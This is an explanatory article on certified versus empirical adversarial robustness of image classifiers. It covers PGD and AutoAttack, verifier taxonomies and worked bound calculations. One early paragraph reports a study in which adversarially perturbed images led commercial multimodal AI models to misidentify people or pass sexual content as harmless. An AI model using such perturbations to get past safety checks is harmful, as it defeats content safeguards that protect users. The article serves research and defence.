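# Certified and empirical adversarial robustness: what surveys report about the gap between them

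## Two ways to measure robustness: attack and proof

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep classifying an input correctly after someone has changed the input slightly to cause an error. Researchers measure it in two ways. They can attack the network and count the test inputs on which every attack fails, which gives an empirical score. They can also try to prove, for each input, that no change within a stated limit could cause an error, which gives a certified score. Certified scores are lower, often by a wide margin.

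*SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) gathers much of the evidence on this difference. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of paper common at computer-security conferences that organises existing work, compares its results on equal terms and identifies open problems rather than proposing a new method. The paper first appeared online in 2020, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published it in 2023. It classifies the proof-based methods, benchmarks more than 20 of them, and includes a leaderboard of the best published results up to August 2022.

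### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then mislabels it after someone adds a perturbation too faint to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such perturbations by searching for the small change that most increased a network's prediction error. The same perturbation often fooled a second network trained on different data. Biggio and colleagues had independently evaded simpler classifiers in a similar way, according to the history in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

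The weakness persists in commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used existing attack techniques to compute perturbations against publicly available image models. They then showed the altered pictures to systems whose internals they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or pass sexual content as harmless, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

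To measure how slight a change is, researchers treat an image as a list of values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. The perturbation is the list of changes to those values, and a norm measures its size as a single number. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest size the attacker may use, and all inputs within that radius of the original form a "ball" around it. For an input with only two values, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond, the ℓ2 ball a circle and the ℓ∞ ball a square.

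Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Even when all 3,072 values change at once, the picture looks almost the same.

Radii in different norms are not interchangeable. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.74 and ℓ1 size 96, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and radius. Li and colleagues note that at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could do well.

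### Scoring a network by attacking it

Most attacks follow the network's own gradients. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer little weight. An attacker holds the network fixed and changes the image so as to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes many small steps:

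1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would hurt the network more.
3. Move every value by a fixed small step α in the harmful direction.
4. If the result has left the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the network's answer is wrong.

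In symbols, with Π for the projection, L for the loss, θ for the network's weights and y for the correct class, one round is

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

The same attack supplies a defence. Adversarial training runs PGD on the training images and teaches the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over training examples, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause,

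min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 PGD steps of 2 levels each inside an ℓ∞ radius of 8 levels. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. The same network's accuracy under attack fell as the attack took more steps, from 56.1% against the one-step method to 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

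Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks, but PGD proved to be a poor measure of robustness for many others. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced its failures partly to the fixed step size and partly to the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

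Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that shrink the step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not vanish when the network's scores are large. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Square Attack searches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 network in their tests, 79.67% of images survived the improved PGD with the usual loss, but 40.22% survived the full ensemble.

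Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and, for all but one, measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points, and for 8 it exceeded 30. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

### Why researchers turned to proofs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding randomness or a step that has no derivative, but did not remove the adversarial examples. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, either by averaging over the randomness or by replacing the step with a smooth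 approximation when computing gradients. Adversarial training did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 under attack.

One response was to demand adaptive attacks, which researchers design against the particular defence under test. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen further defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate such testing. That conclusion is in tension with AutoAttack, which is automatic by design, though Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test.

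Athalye and colleagues state that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. No finite list of failed attacks can show that. Adversarial training has the same problem, because PGD only approximates the worst perturbation. Brau and colleagues point out that the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not guarantee that the true loss is low.

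A proof makes a stronger claim than an empirical score and is easier to refute. Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample inside the stated radius disproves a certificate. An empirical score of 55%, for example, already allows for failures, so one more does not contradict it.

### Proof as a minimisation

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Write f_y(x) for the score of the correct class y and f_y′(x) for the score of some wrong class y′. The difference f_y(x) − f_y′(x) is the margin, and the network prefers y to y′ exactly when the margin is positive. To prove an input x safe, Li and colleagues ask for the smallest margin anywhere in the ball of radius ε around x:

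M(y, y′) = min over x′ in the ball of [ f_y(x′) − f_y′(x′) ].

If M(y, y′) is positive for every wrong class y′, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction, so the input is certifiably robust. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image requires nine minimisations, one for each wrong class.

An attack gives an upper bound on this minimum, because it evaluates the margin only at particular points of the ball. A verifier, an algorithm that tries to prove a given network safe around a given input, usually computes a guaranteed lower bound. Suppose the true minimum for some image is 0.4, so the image is safe. An attack might get the margin down to 1.1 and fail to find an error. A verifier might establish only that the margin never drops below −0.3, which fails to prove the image safe because a negative bound doesn't rule out an error.

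Finding the exact minimum would remove the uncertainty. A verifier is complete if it fails to prove safety only when an adversarial example exists; an incomplete verifier may also fail on safe inputs, as in the example above. An attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed would be a complete verifier. For common types of network, however, the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The families of verification methods differ largely in how they handle this difficulty.

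### Four accuracies and the inequality between them

Fix one network, one test set, one norm and one radius. Four figures then describe the network:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacks that researchers tried.
- True robust accuracy is the share for which no successful attack within the radius exists. It is usually unknown.
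- Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves safe within the radius.

Their order follows from the definitions. If a verifier has proved an input safe, no successful attack on it exists, so every certified input is also truly robust. If no successful attack exists, the attacks that researchers tried must have failed, so every truly robust input also survives testing. Counting inputs and dividing by the size of the test set gives

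certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy is at least as high as all three, because the ball includes the unaltered image. The first inequality requires a proof that always holds, but some methods give certificates that may be wrong with a small chosen probability, such as 0.1%. A stronger attack or a better verifier can only narrow the gap, by lowering the empirical figure or raising the certified one.

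In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, a network classifies 80 correctly. An attack fails on 55 of those, and a verifier proves 35 safe.

| Images | Result | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Wrong without any attack | Not robust |
| 25 | Correct, but the attack succeeds | Not robust |
| 20 | Survives the attack, no proof | Undecided |
| 35 | Proved safe | Robust |

True robust accuracy lies between 35% and 55%. Each of the 20 undecided images either has an adversarial example that the attack missed, or is safe but the verifier was too imprecise to prove it. If 12 have adversarial examples and 8 are safe, true robust accuracy is 43%. A perfect attack would then lower the empirical figure from 55% to 43%, and a perfect verifier would raise the certified figure from 35% to 43%. The totals 80, 55 and 35 are equally consistent with all 20 images having adversarial examples or with none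 having them, and only a better attack or a better proof would distinguish these cases.

### Two different gaps

The 20-point gap in this example is one network's empirical robust accuracy minus its certified accuracy. Both are measured with the same weights and test images, so the gap can come only from attacks that are too weak, proofs that are too loose, or both.

Published comparisons often report the gap between the best networks rather than the gap on a single network. This is the highest empirical robust accuracy of any network minus the highest certified accuracy of any network, at the same norm and radius. The two records usually belong to different networks. For example, network A might score 65% under attack and 0% certified, because the verifier runs out of time on every image, while network B scores 44% under attack and 40% certified. The gap is 65 points on A and 4 points on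 B. If A's 65% and B's 40% are the two records, the gap between the best networks is 25 points.

The gap between the best empirical accuracy and the best certified accuracy is at least as large as the gap on the certified record-holder, B, and at most as large as the gap on the empirical record-holder, A. Within those limits, it depends on the two networks' design and training as well as on the verifier. A perfect verifier could add at most 4 points to B's certified accuracy, because B's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 44%. The same verifier applied to A might show that most of its 65% is real, or that much of it is not. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are logically independent. A network can be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and a simple linear classifier is trivial to certify even when tiny perturbations defeat it. Explaining the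 gap between the best networks therefore also requires explaining what is lost when a network is designed and trained to be provable. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, Li and colleagues put the certified record at 40.06% and the best accuracy under strong attacks at more than 65%.

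## How surveys classify certification methods

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for proving networks robust, which differ in what they can prove, which networks they cover and how much computation they need. Li and colleagues arrange the methods in a tree, dividing them first by completeness, then by whether the certificate is deterministic, then by the kind of network covered, and last by technique.

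### The tree of Li, Xie and Li

The first split is between verifiers that solve the margin minimisation exactly and those that only compute a lower bound on the minimum. The second is between deterministic and probabilistic verifiers. A deterministic verifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. A probabilistic verifier uses random sampling, so it can wrongly certify such an input, but the probability of this is at most a limit fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

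Li and colleagues restate both splits, complete versus incomplete and deterministic versus probabilistic, in terms of the errors a verifier can make. A complete verifier has no false negatives (safe inputs left uncertified), and a deterministic one has no false positives (unsafe inputs certified). The two splits allow four classes, but the tree has only three because they knew of no method that was both complete and probabilistic.

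The complete methods in the tree apply to feed-forward ReLU networks. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A ReLU neuron therefore has two modes and is linear within each. A complete verifier can in principle check every combination of modes, but a network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2^1000 combinations.

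Incomplete deterministic methods cover a wider range of networks. Most handle general networks, though their inventors usually started with ReLU. Some need a network with a small Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input), and one needs smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The probabilistic methods all apply to smoothed networks, which classify an input by a majority vote over the predictions for noisy copies of it.

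At the last level the tree lists these techniques:

- Solver-based methods translate the network into logical formulas (SMT) or a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and pass it to a general-purpose solver. The extended simplex method adapts a classic algorithm for linear programs. Branch and bound splits the problem on neurons' modes until simple bounds settle each case. All of these are complete.
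- Linear relaxation encloses the possible values of each neuron in a larger set described by linear inequalities. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a lowest and a highest value per neuron. Zonotope and polyhedra variants also track how each neuron depends on the input, and duality-based variants bound the minimisation through its dual problem. Linear programming uses the best inequalities available for single neurons, and multi-neuron relaxation bounds several neurons jointly.
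- Semidefinite programming (SDP) relaxes the problem to a convex one over matrices.
- Lipschitz methods bound how fast the class scores can change. Curvature methods bound how fast their slope can change.
- Randomized smoothing derives a certificate from the votes of the noisy copies. Most versions use only each class's share of the vote, which Li and colleagues call zeroth-order information. First-order versions also estimate how quickly the shares change as the input moves.

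### Training classes and the verifiers they suit

Most verifiers prove little about a network's robustness unless the network was trained to suit them. Li and colleagues therefore also classify training methods and link each class to the verifiers it helps.

Regularisation-based training penalises properties of a network that hinder a verifier. For branch and bound, it penalises unstable neurons, whose mode can change within the ball, because more of them means more cases to check. For Lipschitz and curvature methods, it penalises a large Lipschitz constant or large curvature.

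Relaxation-based training uses a method such as interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute an upper bound on the worst loss in the perturbation ball, then minimises that bound. It suits linear relaxation verifiers, and also solvers and branch-and-bound methods, which usually rely on linear relaxation for their bounds.

Augmentation-based training adds random noise to the training images to prepare the network for the noisy copies it must classify under randomized smoothing.

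A verifier may certify nothing on a network whose training method doesn't suit it. Li and colleagues trained seven network designs for CIFAR-10 twice, once with PGD adversarial training and once with CROWN-IBP, a relaxation-based method, and tested them at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. IBP certified 0% of the test images on every adversarially trained network and between 25% and 38% on those trained with CROWN-IBP. Complete and relaxation-based verifiers can likewise fail on networks trained on noisy images, which can have many unstable neurons and loose linear bounds. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier, and each entry on Li and colleagues' leaderboard pairs a training method with a matching verifier.

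### Norms, scale, running time and tightness

The table below condenses Li and colleagues' table comparing the verification methods. Brackets mark norms that a method supports less tightly. Running times show worst-case growth for a network with l layers of w neurons each, and S is the number of noisy copies. An ordinary forward pass takes time proportional to lw².

| Method | Norms | Largest dataset | Running time | Tightness |
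|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers, extended simplex | mainly ℓ∞ | MNIST | 2^(lw) | exact |
| MILP solvers | mainly ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 2^(lw) | exact |
| Branch and bound | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 2^(lw) | exact |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | ℓ∞ (ℓ2, ℓ1) | CIFAR-10 | lw³ to 2^(lw) | T7 |
| SDP | ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | polynomial, above lw³ | T6 |
| Linear programming | ℓ∞ (ℓ2, ℓ1) | CIFAR-10 | polynomial, above lw³ | T5 |
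| Polyhedra, duality | ℓ∞ (ℓ2, ℓ1) | Tiny ImageNet | lw³ | T4 |
| Zonotope | ℓ∞ (ℓ2, ℓ1) | Tiny ImageNet | lw³ | T3 |
| IBP | ℓ∞ (ℓ2, ℓ1) | Tiny ImageNet | lw² | T2 |
| Lipschitz bound, general network | ℓ2 | Tiny ImageNet | lw² | T1 |
| Lipschitz bound, specially built layers | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | Tiny ImageNet | lw² | unranked |
| Curvature | ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | lw³ | unranked |
| Smoothing, vote shares only | ℓ2, ℓ1 (ℓ∞) | ImageNet | S·lw² | ST1 to ST3 |
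| Smoothing, first-order | ℓ2, ℓ1 (ℓ∞) | ImageNet | S·lw² | ST4 |
| Smoothing, deterministic | ℓ1 | ImageNet | S·lw² | unranked |

Li and colleagues measured a method's scale by the dataset with the largest inputs on which published work had used it to certify robustness at a radius of at least 1/255, the smallest radius they had seen in the literature for these datasets. An MNIST image (a handwritten digit) has 784 values, a CIFAR-10 image 3,072 and a Tiny ImageNet image 12,288. A full ImageNet photograph, at the usual crop of 224 × 224 pixels, has 150,528. To qualify, a method must produce a useful result as well as finish running. IBP takes little more computation than running the network, so it runs on ImageNet models, but its bounds there are too loose to prove anything, so the table lists Tiny ImageNet for it.

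One weakness of this measure is that it does not fix the norm. Changing every value of an ImageNet photograph by 1/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.5, nearly 400 times an ℓ2 radius of 1/255, so certifying a radius of 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm is not equivalent to certifying the same radius in ℓ2. The measure also counts a verifier's results on networks trained to suit it. According to Li and colleagues, complete verifiers can handle about 100,000 neurons after such training but only about 10,000 without it.

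The tightness ranks run from T1, the loosest, to T7 for ordinary networks and from ST1 to ST4 for smoothed ones. Li and colleagues based the T order on their own benchmark for T1 to T3, theoretical analysis for T3 to T5, and experiments in two other papers for T6 and T7. The theoretical analysis assumes that the methods start from the same bounds on the inner layers. The ranks show only order, so the step from T1 to T2 may be much larger or smaller than the step from T6 to T7.

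The ranks ST4 and T7 are not comparable because they apply to different functions. T ranks concern bounds on an ordinary network's scores, while ST ranks concern bounds on the majority vote of a smoothed classifier, which can give different answers from the original network even on unaltered images.

A higher-ranked method can certify fewer images, because a tight method may run out of time. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, which allowed 60 seconds per image, linear programming (T5) certified no images on five of the seven CROWN-IBP networks, while IBP (T2) certified between 28% and 38% on the same five.

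### The trade-off between scale and tightness

Li and colleagues conclude from the table that no verifier is both scalable and tight. On ordinary networks, the exact methods and those ranked T5 or higher scale no further than CIFAR-10, and only looser methods scale beyond it. Only smoothed networks had certificates on ImageNet. They add that smoothing gives no non-trivial guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks at that scale. However, their leaderboard lists a certified accuracy of 38.2% on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, so the statement can only hold for larger radii.

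A theorem from complexity theory supports the pattern. Suppose exact verification could prove a network safe up to some radius ε₀ around an input. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify any constant fraction of ε₀, however small. The theorem concerns the worst case, so fast verifiers may still do well on the networks people train in practice.

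The table shows the trade-off only coarsely, as a single step down in scale. Methods from T1 to T4 all scale to Tiny ImageNet, while those from T5 to T7 and the better exact methods scale only to CIFAR-10. SDP is an exception to the trade-off because it is both looser and slower than exact search. On a network with around a thousand neurons, SDP takes between several hours and a day, while complete verifiers can finish within minutes. Li and colleagues recommend against using SDP for now.

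Li and colleagues explain the trade-off by saying that every verifier computes an abstraction of the network, a simplified description of how it can behave inside the perturbation ball. This is similar to abstract interpretation, an established technique for analysing computer programs. Linear relaxation describes the network's possible outputs with a set of inequalities. Branch and bound splits the problem into pieces, describes each one, and splits again wherever a description is too coarse. Smoothing describes the classifier by its measured vote shares. A more precise description lets the verifier prove more but takes longer to compute. Certified training shapes the network so that even a simple description is accurate. For networks trained without it, Li and colleagues advise using the most precise verifier that can finish on a network of that size.

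This account fits smoothing less well, because extra computation cannot remove all of the imprecision. Drawing more noisy copies gives a more accurate estimate of the vote shares, but a zeroth-order method uses no other information about the classifier. Two classifiers with the same shares under the same noise therefore receive the same radius, even if one is much harder to fool than the other.

### How other surveys divide the field

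Brau and colleagues classify methods by whether they improve a network's robustness, certify it, or do both. Adversarial training falls in the first group and formal verification in the second. Randomized smoothing and networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound do both, though smoothing certifies robustness only with high probability.

This division is easier to apply than a four-level tree, but it leaves out relaxation-based training, which also makes networks more robust and easier to certify. This is a large omission, because on Li and colleagues' leaderboard, a network trained and certified with interval bounds ranks first on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, with 97.95% certified accuracy, and another result of the same kind ranks third on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

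The two surveys also use "verification" and "certification" differently. For Li and colleagues, the words are nearly synonyms, because a verifier provides a certification whenever it proves an input safe. Brau and colleagues use "verification" for methods that take a given radius and either prove that the prediction is constant within it or return "unknown", and "certification" for methods that take only the input and return a radius. A complete verifier can find such a radius by bisection, halving the range of possible radii with each test, but each test is a new and possibly very long computation. A network with a known Lipschitz constant yields its radius from a single forward pass.

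As Brau and colleagues define it, a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a network that mistakes a cat for a dog can still have a valid certificate for "dog". Li and colleagues also require the predicted label to be correct, which rules out this case. This difference does not affect certified accuracy, because Brau and colleagues count only certified images that the network classifies correctly.

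The surveys disagree more substantially about where smoothing belongs. Li and colleagues separate it from most Lipschitz methods at the second level of the tree, since its certificates are usually probabilistic. Brau and colleagues treat it as a Lipschitz method. They show that after a fixed rescaling of the vote shares, the smoothed classifier has a Lipschitz constant that depends only on the amount of noise, and that the standard smoothing radius follows from it. Li and colleagues also list a Lipschitz derivation, but as one leaf among the smoothing methods. Brau and colleagues' grouping fits the mathematics better, but the tree's division may be more useful to someone who has to run the classifier on thousands of noisy copies of each image. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, organise the foundations of their tutorial around Lipschitz methods and smoothing,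 with no part for exact search or linear relaxation.

Two longer reviews also start from the Lipschitz constant. *Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from the Perspective of Lipschitz Calculus* (Zühlke and Kudenko, 2025) mostly covers estimating the constant of an unconstrained network, according to Brau and colleagues, who concentrate on networks built to have a small one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) covers theory, estimation, regularisation and certified robustness, and it adds missing proofs and corrects wrong ones from earlier work. All this material takes up only a few rows in Li and colleagues' table.

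Surveys from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, begin with how to state the problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes 39 works by three components: how each specifies the property to prove, how it reduces the network to a formal model, and how it reasons about that model. Two methods can therefore share a model but reason about it differently, which a classification into a single tree would not show. The framework also covers cases where a verifier finds a counterexample that may hold only for the simplified model and not for the network itself. If so, the user refines the model and tries again.

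Meng and colleagues identify a trade-off between completeness and scale as the main difficulty, similar to the one in Li and colleagues' survey. But Meng and colleagues' scope is much narrower, since they consider only fully connected networks with three common activation functions, assume full access to the weights, and require yes-or-no answers. This largely excludes randomized smoothing, which needs no access to the weights and gives its answers with a stated probability. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) likewise divides earlier verifiers into solver-based and relaxation-based ones. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2026) uses broader categories, grouping verification and certification together as the response to deliberate attacks and separating them from tests for random image corruption.

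*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) groups smoothing methods by the type of noise they use. Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction certifies a round ℓ2 ball, while other distributions certify regions of other shapes, including ones that extend further in some directions than in others. The overview covers negative results separately, and several of these suggest that smoothed models inherently lose accuracy. Li and colleagues also discuss the choice of noise, but their taxonomy sorts smoothing methods by the information each method collects.

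Neither arrangement covers sampling error in much detail. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a three-way trade-off between the number of noisy copies, the chance of wrongly declaring an input robust, and the chance of wrongly declaring it not robust. Li and colleagues' table includes only the number of copies, as the factor S. A smoothed classifier can fail to certify a safe input because the bound is loose or because it used too few samples, and more computing time fixes only the second problem.

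### Methods that fit the 2023 tree badly

Li and colleagues' survey already included some methods that do not fit neatly into the classification tree. Smoothing with a particular kind of discrete noise gives deterministic certificates against ℓ1 attacks, so smoothed networks appear among both deterministic and probabilistic methods. GCP-CROWN extracts constraints from a MILP solver, adds them to linear bounds, and uses the result inside branch and bound, combining three techniques that the tree classifies separately. Li and colleagues' own double-sampling method measures vote shares under a second noise distribution. It collects more than the usual zeroth-order information but no gradients, so it falls between the two smoothing branches.

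Whether a method is complete also depends on the network it is applied to. Branch and bound is complete on ReLU networks because each neuron has only two linear modes, so every case can be reduced to a linear problem. It is incomplete on general networks, where this reduction is not always possible. The taxonomy tree, however, divides methods into complete and incomplete two levels before it divides them by type of network.

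Newer work has also made the scale column out of date. Among the papers that Brau and colleagues cite, Hu, Zou and colleagues brought deterministic certification to ImageNet in 2023 with Lipschitz-based networks. LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson presented in 2026, extends the approach to billion-parameter models. Both would fall under Lipschitz methods, whose limit in the table is Tiny ImageNet, so smoothed networks are no longer the only ones that reach ImageNet. LipNeXt also fits poorly into the training classes, because it uses a hard constraint rather than a penalty, a relaxation or added noise. Its optimiser keeps certain weight matrices orthogonal at every step, so that they never amplify a perturbation.

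Other methods define small perturbations differently or certify a different kind of system. Brau and colleagues describe 2025 work by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that certifies text classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Its radius is a number of edits, so it does not fit in a table with columns for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* addresses systems that combine neural networks with probabilistic logical reasoning, so a proof has to cover the reasoning as well as the network. Li and colleagues discussed other perturbations, such as rotations and word substitutions, and other models, such as decision trees, but treated them as extensions outside the main classification.

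## Checking a finished network: exact search and linear bounds

A verifier for a finished network leaves the weights fixed and tries to prove that the margin stays positive throughout the ball. Only the ReLU neurons in a feed-forward ReLU network are nonlinear, so the methods differ mainly in how they treat those neurons.

The differences already appear in a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one input x and two neurons, and its margin is

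f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The original input is x = 0 and the radius is 1, so the attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1. Let a be the output of the first neuron, ReLU(x), and b the output of the second, ReLU(x − 0.5). From x = −1 to 0, both neurons output zero and the margin is 0.6. Between 0 and 0.5, only a grows, and the margin falls to 0.1. Beyond 0.5, b also grows and raises the margin twice as fast as a lowers it, so the margin returns to 0.6 at x = 1. The exact minimum is therefore 0.1, which is above zero, so the input is safe. A plot is enough to find the minimum here because the network has only one input, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, which is too many to plot the function or try every point.

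### Stable and unstable neurons

The number that enters a ReLU is its pre-activation, p. Most verifiers first compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on p over the ball. If l is at least 0, the neuron passes its input on unchanged. If u is at most 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, meaning it is linear throughout the ball, and a verifier can represent it exactly. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable.

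Both neurons in the example are unstable, since p ranges from −1 to 1 for the first and from −1.5 to 0.5 for the second. At a radius of 0.4, the second neuron's range would be −0.9 to −0.1, so it would be stable. Larger radii generally leave more neurons unstable. Loose bounds have the same effect, because a computed range may straddle zero when the true range does not.

### Interval bound propagation

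IBP starts from the range of each input value and pushes the ranges through the network one layer at a time. For a layer with weight matrix W and constants c, the new ranges are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + c,  upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + c,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A positive weight passes a low value on as a low value, while a negative weight turns a high value into a low one. ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. A layer costs four matrix-vector products.

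In the example, a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5. The margin is smallest when a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 0.6 − 1 + 2·0 = −0.4, so IBP fails to prove the input safe.

The error comes from combining values that never occur together. The first neuron outputs 1 only at x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 0.5. IBP computes a separate range for each neuron without tracking that both depend on the same x. The same error occurs at every further layer, starting from ranges that are already too wide, so IBP proves almost nothing about ordinary deep networks.

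### The triangle relaxation and linear programming

A tighter method keeps the link between a neuron's output z and its pre-activation p. For an unstable neuron, it replaces the equation z = ReLU(p) by three inequalities:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ p,  z ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of z against p, they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true function follows the two lower edges, and the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains it, provided l and u are exact. The rest of the triangle is error added by the relaxation. This error is greatest at p = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 for the first neuron in the example and 0.375 for the second. This maximum approaches zero as either l or u does.

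Replacing every ReLU in this way turns minimising the margin into a linear program. Its objective and constraints are all linear, so standard solvers can solve it in polynomial time. In the example, the constraints that matter are a ≤ (x + 1)/2, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. The minimum is at x = 0.5, where b is 0 and a is 0.75, although the true value of a there is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. This is tighter than the IBP bound because both neurons must share the same x, but it is still negative, so it does not prove the input safe.

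The most precise version also uses linear programs to find l and u, solving two per neuron and working forward layer by layer. Li and colleagues report that this takes several hours to several days per image on a typical CIFAR-10 network.

### Replacing the solver with lines

Faster methods, of which CROWN is the best known, avoid the solver by keeping one line above each ReLU and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line gives the bound z ≥ λp, which is valid for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes these lines for the neurons, using the lower line where a neuron has a positive weight and the upper line where it has a negative one. The last substitution gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input, so a simple formula gives its minimum over a ball.

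For the example, this gives

f(x) ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2λ(x − 0.5) = (0.1 − λ) + (2λ − 0.5)x,

whose minimum between −1 and 1 is 0.1 − λ − |2λ − 0.5|. The result depends heavily on λ. A slope of 1 gives −2.4, and a slope of 0 gives −0.4, the same as IBP. The best choice, 0.25, gives −0.15 and so matches the linear program.

Fast-Lin, an early method of this type, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which happens to give the best slope in this example. Another common rule sets the slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines, and here it picks 0. α-CROWN starts from initial slopes and improves them jointly across all neurons by gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the user can stop at any time and still have a valid, if less precise, bound.

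Two other families of methods reach similar results. Zonotope methods enclose each ReLU between parallel lines and also get −0.15 in the example. Duality-based methods multiply each constraint by a non-negative weight and add the results. For instance, weighting b ≥ 0 by 0.75 and b ≥ x − 0.5 by 0.25 gives b ≥ 0.25(x − 0.5), the best lower line found above.

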